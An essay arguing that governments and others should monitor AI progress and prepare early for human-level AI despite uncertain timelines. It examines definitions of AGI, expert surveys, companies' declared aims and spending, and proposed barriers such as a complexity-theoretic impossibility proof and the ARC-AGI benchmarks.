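# Reasons to monitor AI progress and prepare early when timelines are uncertain

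## The argument and its terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that could do roughly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Several large companies are trying to build it, and they usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its 2018 charter to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but concedes that the timeline is uncertain.

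Some researchers conclude that governments, and anyone else with something at stake, should follow AI progress closely and start preparing before they know whether AI companies will succeed in building AGI. Critics answer that the prospect is too remote or too vague to plan for, or that it distracts from present problems. The two sides disagree partly because people mean different things by "AGI", and partly because some people treat arguments for monitoring the technology as arguments for holding it back.

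### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the field of AI. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good later described how this could happen, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He saw none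 of this as a reason to go slowly, and he opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked what happens if AI researchers succeed. In *Human Compatible*, he likens this to a scene in a David Lodge novel in which a young critic asks a panel of eminent theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the panel has no answer. The textbook that Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995 ends with a section on the question but reaches no firm conclusion. Russell put it to an audience of AI researchers in 2013, with slides, *The Future of AI*, that lead up to "What should we do now?" Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy focused on AI's effects on the world rather than on what the machines would be like. In *Some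 Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called very high uncertainty the only defensible position on timing, but estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years and considered that enough to make the subject a major funding priority.

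### What would count as success

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions leave out economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of human test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent overall. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

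Surveys use a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) polled 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to disregard tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The survey also asked about full automation of labour, which has an almost identical definition but covers every occupation instead of every task. Since occupations are made of tasks, one would expect both to arrive at about the same time. But the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

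Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Respondents to the labour question first had to think about particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have changed their expectations. Some may also have pictured adoption, despite the instruction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make that mistake when they describe the labour forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording excludes.

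Transformative AI is a looser notion, because it concerns effects. Karnofsky's detailed version offers three routes, any of which would do:

- AI could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
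- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

A system could take the first or third route while lacking many human abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the term for this reason. They add that a transformative change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it had. They give the example of electricity. Removing it now would probably cause a great many deaths, since healthcare and trade depend on it.

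The same system could meet some of these definitions and fail others. One example is a system that outperforms people at most paid work but cannot retain what it learns and relies on written notes instead. It would meet OpenAI's definition. It could not score above 90 per cent on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, so it would not be AGI by their standard. It would also fall short of HLMI as long as an electrician could rewire an old house better or more cheaply. But it would probably count as transformative under Karnofsky's wage test, provided it cost no more than the workers it could replace.

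Definitions of AGI also give conflicting results for real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing, efficiency in learning new skills, or levels of capability, and there was too little evidence about replaced labour to judge it under the economic definitions. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results may no longer hold. It therefore helps to ask anyone who announces or dismisses AGI which test they have in mind. Governments should also look beyond the AGI threshold because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a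 system that fails every definition could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. Grace and colleagues built theirs by asking each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaging the curves. A timeline can reach 50% decades from now and still include a real chance of arrival much sooner. In theirs, the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 was one in ten.

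The stage a forecast date refers to also matters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. The length of the delay is hard to estimate from history. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

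### Measuring, monitoring, forecasting and preparing

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing the same measurements over time to detect meaningful changes.

The evaluation group METR publishes estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete in about half of its attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's estimate was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025. Making one such estimate is measurement. Repeating it for each new model is monitoring, and without the repeated estimates no one could tell that five hours was above the earlier exponential trend. Extending the series to guess when agents will manage a month's work is forecasting. Preparation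 is whatever people do now to be better placed later, such as training inspectors, securing the software of a power grid or settling who makes which decisions in an emergency. A government can do one of these well and another badly. For example, it might collect excellent figures but have no plan that depends on them.

### Six premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Well-funded groups aim to build human-level AI.
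2. No known barrier rules out their success. A barrier is anything that would stop or long delay human-level AI, whether in principle, in current methods or in resources.
3. The date is uncertain, and nobody can exclude an early one.
4. The effects would be large and hard to reverse.
5. Useful preparation takes time, and it costs less than being unprepared.
6. Monitoring yields information that people can act on.

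Premise 3 is only that human-level AI could come early, and none of the premises is a prediction that it will come soon, or at all. Premise 3 relies on premises 1 and 2, because an early date would be hard to take seriously if nobody were trying to build human-level AI, or if everybody knew of an obstacle. The effects in premise 4 could be good or bad. The industrial revolution would easily satisfy that premise, and most people would call it good on balance.

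The argument depends most on premise 5, which is probably also the easiest to attack. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. The principle is sound, but it is harder to apply to AI than the example suggests. The asteroid has a known date and a known effect, and engineers could say roughly what kind of device they needed. People preparing for AI have to choose what to do without knowing any of that, and some of what they build early may turn out to be useless.

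Whittlestone and Clark support premise 6 with two past cases. Researchers worked on image recognition and the techniques behind faked video for well over a decade before legislators became concerned about them, and governments could have followed that work throughout. These cases show that the information was available, but it is harder to say whether anyone would have acted on it.

### Watch, prepare or restrict

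People draw three conclusions from these premises: that governments and others should watch AI progress, that they should prepare for human-level AI, and that they should restrict its development. A person can accept one and reject the next.

The case for monitoring AI progress requires that an early date is possible (premise 3), that the stakes justify the expense (premise 4), and that the information is usable (premise 6). It does not require premise 5, because a government could monitor progress, wait for the signal and then act if every useful preparation were quick.

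The case for preparing early depends on premises 3, 4 and 5, but not on premise 6. If monitoring gave no usable warning, the case would be stronger, because nobody could count on hearing in time. The case also doesn't require a confident forecast. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a consensus paper, refers only to a possibility when it calls society's response "incommensurate with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress". The premises do not settle how much to prepare. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently, because they value different outcomes, face different constraints or tolerate different risks.

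The case for restriction needs more than premises 1 to 4. Its supporters also have to show that unrestricted development would probably do serious harm, that limits would prevent this harm, and that preventing it would outweigh the limits' drawbacks, including delayed or lost benefits. Informed people dispute each of these claims. Vinge thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, but he also thought prohibition was futile. He argued that advances gave such a large competitive advantage that banning them would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed on a form of preparation, which was to give higher priority to work on reducing the risks.

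### How far AI has come

The 2023 survey also shows how quickly expectations can move. A similar survey a year earlier had put even odds of HLMI at 2060. Grace and colleagues found that the date had since come forward by 13 years, after moving by one year over the six years before the earlier survey.

The systems have changed quickly too. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, less than half the score of GPT-5, released two years later. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got seven points out of ten for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, for which GPT-4 got none. AI has also begun to contribute to its own development. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself".

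The same scores were very uneven. Besides its zero for storing new memories, GPT-5 got only four points out of ten each for working memory and for retrieving what it knew, a category that penalizes invented facts. A system with these gaps is not HLMI, which requires the ability to do every task. But the scores date from 2025, and after such a steep rise they are a poor guide to what newer models lack. A system with such gaps could also still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, because great strength in a few fields, such as scientific research, could be enough.

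## What a declared aim to build human-level AI is evidence of

The argument's first premise is that well-funded groups aim to build human-level AI, and the easiest way to check it is to read what they have published. Their declarations are good evidence that an attempt is under way, which is all the premise needs. They are weaker evidence that insiders expect the attempt to succeed, and on their own they are little evidence of whether it will.

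### What the companies have declared

OpenAI has been the most explicit. Besides promising to try to build AGI, it committed in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company's newer principles, from April 2026, focus less on AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But OpenAI has not dropped the aim. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), list three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

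OpenAI has set dates only for automating research. In October 2025 Altman announced an "automated AI research intern" for September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" for March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring to define that researcher rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". The company reached the intern goal on time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every working day of human labour in the research organisation. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

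The criteria for meeting the 2028 goal are less clear. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June only that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of the research alongside people, which is much less than a true automated researcher would do.

Google DeepMind is more restrained about its aim. It traces its origins to a laboratory that set out in 2010 to build "general AI systems", and it says that AI will "ultimately" become AGI. Keep the Future Human, a campaign against building AGI, quotes the company's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the pursuit of general AI was part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind, so the aim may have been contractually binding.

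Anthropic has published forecasts more readily than goals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In March 2025 Anthropic said on its website that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In its formal submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) was more cautious, writing only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By June 2026 the expected date was slightly later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capability, held for another year or two.

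Meta's stated target is superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence "is now in sight". He had already told his staff much the same in an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained.

Chinese developers have similar ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main goal.

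### Counting the attempts

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), the first survey of its kind, found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum applied the new methods to 2017, they found that 70 projects had been active then. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and the other 15 projects in the 2020 count were new.

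Both totals are lower bounds, because the surveys relied on public information and searched mainly in English. The definition of an active project was generous, requiring a visible update within three years but no evidence of progress. However, Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. They also listed separately the projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, since it would have been a mistake to infer even a real attempt from the aim those projects declared.

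There seems to be no newer count. The closest is Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases updated in November 2026 that covers revenue, funding, staff and computing power, but not which companies are aiming for AGI. These figures are probably more useful than a count by now. The largest projects in the 2020 survey had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest, and a simple count gives a hobbyist the same weight as Google DeepMind.

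Project size was also a poor guide. The four largest projects in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Anthropic does not appear in the survey because it did not exist yet.

### Intent and capability

Military analysts distinguish an adversary's intentions from its capabilities, and the same distinction applies to AI companies. A declared aim is direct evidence of intent. It becomes convincing evidence of an attempt when the company also hires researchers, buys computers and trains models, as all the companies above do. But a company can try to build human-level AI without being able to. FutureSearch (2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models from Thinking Machines Lab, an ambitious newcomer, scored 25 and 26 on an index of AI capability where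 the top five scored between 54 and 58.

An attempt also doesn't show that the people making it think they will succeed. A goal with a one-in-ten chance of success can be worth pursuing if the benefit is large enough. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival suggests that its founders took the possibility of success seriously, but they could have written it without thinking success was likely.

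A company's declaration that it aims to build human-level AI should raise your estimate of its chance of success only slightly. Suppose you give a company a 20 per cent chance of building human-level AI by some date. Suppose also that companies that will succeed declare the aim 95 per cent of the time, and companies that will fail declare it 80 per cent of the time, because the declaration attracts staff and money either way. Hearing the declaration should then raise your estimate to about 23 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever successful and unsuccessful companies have nearly the same reasons to declare the aim.

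The absence of a declared aim is weak evidence that nobody is trying to build human-level AI. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. OpenAI says in its charter that safety and security concerns will probably reduce what it publishes. A government that relied on declarations could therefore miss the most serious attempts.

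### How earlier aims turned out

Projects that aim to build human-level AI have a poor record. Wang (2007) notes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, that all the ambitious early projects to build a thinking machine failed.

The field's founding document is the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in summer 1956. It conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, quotes this as the founding vision of AI. For the summer itself, the proposal said only that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, though people sometimes remember it as a promise to build human-level AI in that time. Even one of those problems, getting machines to use language, took decades.

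In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He had helped write one of the first AI programs, and few people were better placed to judge. His forecast was wrong, which is a reason not to treat an insider's sincere confidence as evidence that the insider is right.

Unlike Simon's prediction, Japan's Fifth Generation project had a budget, a staff and a plan. The government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year project to develop computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language, and spent roughly $400 million on it. The engineers built much of the specialised hardware they had planned, but it did not produce the intelligence they were aiming for, and ordinary commercial computers soon caught up with it.

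The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme succeeded within a few years, and both started from a mechanism that people already understood. Before the bomb project began, physicists had split uranium atoms and calculated that a fairly small amount of the right isotope would explode. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, rockets had already carried people into space, and engineers could list most of what was missing. Each project also had a clear test of success and enough money for the remaining work. The AI pioneers had no comparable account of how intelligence works, so they could not tell how much was left to do.

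These conditions help, but they do not guarantee success. Physicists have understood for decades how fusion powers the sun, yet fusion power stations have repeatedly missed their expected dates. The five cases are also famous ones, chosen with hindsight, so they cannot provide a success rate. (Whether the number of years people have already spent on AI can supply a probability is a question about timelines.)

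Today's AI companies fall somewhere between the Dartmouth researchers and the Apollo engineers. Like the Apollo engineers, they have working systems that do many of the things they are aiming for, and Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence that capability rises with computing power. But while NASA knew how far away the Moon was, the companies cannot tell from the scaling laws how much computing power human-level AI would need, or whether more computing power would be enough.

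The companies also lack an agreed test of success. In *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a very good product that fell well short of human-level AI. Sun concludes that AGI is better understood as a shared aspiration and a signal of group membership than as a concrete technical milestone.

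### Is it only marketing?

Many critics think the declarations are mainly a sales technique. The essay *AGI Hype* describes AGI talk as a public relations strategy, a fundraising tool and a "policy red herring". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that this works because companies can use fictions about the future more easily than facts, and because the uncertainty keeps speculation going. On this view, AGI talk gives the companies influence over how everyone else plans for AI.

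Warnings about the technology can serve the same purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas American cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

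The companies have a financial motive. Brockman and Sutskever published their explanation of OpenAI's mission on the day the company announced a new legal structure, which it had adopted largely to raise more capital.

But a statement can attract investors and still be sincere. Zuckerberg's memo is some evidence of sincerity because it was addressed to employees. However, the head of a large company must expect such a memo to leak, and may also write it to motivate staff. Warnings of catastrophe are a risky form of advertising, because a government that believed them might impose expensive restrictions. Amodei now wants restrictions that would let the government block a model if independent testing shows that it poses unacceptable risks. A critic could reply that an established company can afford such rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

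If the marketing objection is right, we should give the declarations very little weight as evidence that AGI is near. It does not follow that AGI is far away. Companies with a reason to exaggerate would talk this way in either case, so anyone who wants to know has to look at other evidence. (Whether AGI talk also crowds out more immediate concerns is a separate question about the costs of early attention.)

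Spending is another kind of evidence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), technology companies in the United States and China invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and talent in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. According to VentureBeat, Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and reportedly a billion in one case. Such spending is more credible evidence than words, because a company that does not believe in its own project has a strong reason to avoid it. If a company that would succeed were twice as likely to spend this much as one that would fail, the estimate in the earlier calculation would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

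Announced spending is weaker evidence than money already spent, because a company can scale back its plans. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing capacity alongside OpenAI's research goals.

Even actual spending is ambiguous evidence. A data centre can earn money from chatbots and coding tools even if nobody builds AGI, so investors may be betting only on those products. Much of the money executives spend also belongs to other people. And if one company raises its spending because it fears falling behind, and others follow for the same reason, their combined investment may be little more informative than the first decision.

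Many investors can also make the same mistake at once. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short. Internet traffic eventually grew enormously, so the investors were right about the technology even though they misjudged the timing and the profits. The same could happen with AI. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that the attempt to build human-level AI is serious and will have resources for some time, but much weaker evidence about when, or whether, it will succeed.

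### Why governments paid so little attention

In 2021 the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen asked why governments seemed so relaxed about companies that openly claimed to be developing AGI. Gooen expected that people would notice if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal. A company that dominated AGI might be able to break into weapons systems or control vital parts of the economy, yet officials treated these firms much like any other exciting technology business. Gooen guessed that officials dismissed the claims as overconfident marketing.

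That attitude was not unreasonable, since a declaration shows little about whether a company will succeed. Governments treat other grand corporate ambitions similarly. They regulate and buy rocket launches without planning for a city on Mars, and they police cryptocurrency fraud without preparing for the end of national money. But a low probability of success was a poor reason to ignore AGI altogether, because its possible effects were so large and checking on the companies' progress would have taken few resources.

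Another explanation, according to Amodei, is that AI resembled the latest consumer app to people who looked only at what it could do at the time. He adds that even a government that wanted to act would have struggled to design good policies, because nobody knew what form the effects would take.

By 2025 some critics had the opposite complaint. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that policymakers had become too eager to believe companies that promised AGI. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from release. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in computer networks believed to be highly secure. The article also describes Anthropic's models as increasingly central to American national security. Amodei, too, credits this kind of evidence, more than any forecast, with making policymakers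 readier to act, but he worries that their first measures are at least a year behind the technology.

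## What the absence of a known barrier supports

The companies' money and effort matter only if they could build human-level AI. The argument's second premise is that no known barrier rules this out. There could still be a barrier nobody has found, and the companies could fail even if there is none. How much the premise supports depends on what kinds of barrier people have looked for, and how likely they were to find one if it existed.

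### Four kinds of barrier

People who doubt that human-level AI will change the world soon usually have one of these obstacles in mind:

- Human-level AI is impossible in principle, because no machine could do what a human mind does.
- It is possible, but today's methods will not produce it.
- The methods would work, but the world lacks the computing power, data, energy or money to carry them far enough.
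- Companies will build it, but people and institutions will take decades to make much use of it.

Slow adoption differs from the other possible barriers because it would delay the effects of human-level AI rather than its arrival. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of the effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Slow adoption could still delay arrival indirectly, if disappointing sales led investors to stop paying for larger models.

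The other three are also worth keeping separate, because evidence about one is often irrelevant to another. For example, the human brain is strong evidence that intelligence is physically possible, but it is not evidence about whether AI companies will run out of training text.

### Is it possible in principle?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that AI will match human intelligence, then exceed it, then vastly exceed it. His first premise is that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. His later premises concern what happens once human-level AI exists. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumptions about rapid growth behind those later premises, so someone could accept Thorstad's whole case and still expect human-level AI.

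Chalmers's premise is that AI will come "absent defeaters". In the published version, he defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. The premise would therefore be false if people simply lacked the capacity to build human-level AI. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, read the phrase more broadly. On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), he took it to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading makes the premise trivial, because it would mean only that AI will come unless something stops it.

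Chalmers admits that resource limits are a borderline case, because a shortage could either block a capacity or mean that people never had it. His argument therefore does little to settle whether AI companies will run short of chips or data.

He gives two arguments for the premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

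Several classic objections to AI do not refute these arguments. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought does things no computer program can, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that thinking is not a matter of following explicit rules. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some unusual physical process, engineers could build something that uses it too. John Searle argued that a machine might reproduce human behaviour without having a mind. Even if so, a mindless machine that did every job as well as a person would still count as human-level AI and would change the world just as much. The remaining objection is that something non-physical in the mind affects what people do and cannot be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

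The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since it consists of about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter and runs on roughly 20 watts. It is much weaker evidence that people can build an equivalent soon. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people did not build a working aeroplane until 1903. Evolution may also have needed an enormous amount of luck, as Chalmers concedes. We cannot infer how much from our own existence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

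Some AI researchers have doubted that superhuman machines are even possible. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He objects that the report offers no argument for this, and asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compares the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell is right that the report gives no argument, but he probably reads too much into the sentence. He treats it as a denial that even human-level AI is possible, when it is about superhuman robots of the kind seen in films.

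### A proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a more serious attempt to establish a barrier in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could do it in principle. But they claim to prove that creating such a machine by learning from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the task that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. If the proof worked, it would apply to every learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

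The proof has five steps.

1. Imagine an engineer who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples of situations paired with the ways people behave in them, and can use any learning method to look for a program below some maximum length.
2. Set a very low standard for success. Suppose that a quarter of all possible behaviours would pass as human in a given situation. A program that chose at random would then succeed 25 per cent of the time. The engineer's program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex, and the engineer only has to find such a program some of the time.
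3. Take a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In "Perfect-vs-Chance", the input is a source of strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is either zero or one. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy because the two cases are so far apart, but a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that it is intractable.
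4. Now suppose that the engineer has a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, it doesn't.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

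Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof makes a mistake about where the engineer's examples come from. At the start they come from human behaviour, but by the fourth step they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method learns quickly from every such source, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

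Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can already do. The mathematics does not change if you replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet programs have classified those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, at least with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If the data include their written working, learning may become much easier. Without it, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, and failing at such a task wouldn't make an AI less than human.

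A problem can also be intractable in the worst case and still have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice. No computer could search every possible game of chess, but chess programs easily beat the best human players. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about hard problems in general. P = NP is the proposition that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think it is false, but the post argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that would follow if it were true.

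The claim that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable also depends on the conjecture that P does not equal NP, or strictly on a slightly stronger version of it. In November 2026 AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for the main problem, but P versus NP remains open. Many estimates of how hard such problems are depend on another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced an AI-generated disproof of that hypothesis, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. This does not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, but it makes it riskier to infer "astronomically expensive" from "intractable" without further argument.

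None of this proves that learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Learning systems work well when their built-in assumptions suit the data, and researchers may never find assumptions that suit all human behaviour.

### Two tests that AI systems used to fail

Limits on current methods are easier to look for, because anyone can set a task and see whether the best systems fail at it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, and memorised knowledge is little help. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In June 2024, Chollet helped launch a prize for the test, and the prize's organisers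 argued that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76 and 88 per cent, depending on how much computing power it used.

Chollet and colleagues (2025) described a harder version in *ARC-AGI-2*, and o3 scored 3 per cent on it. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which uses small interactive environments where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. At launch, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard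 one. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up.

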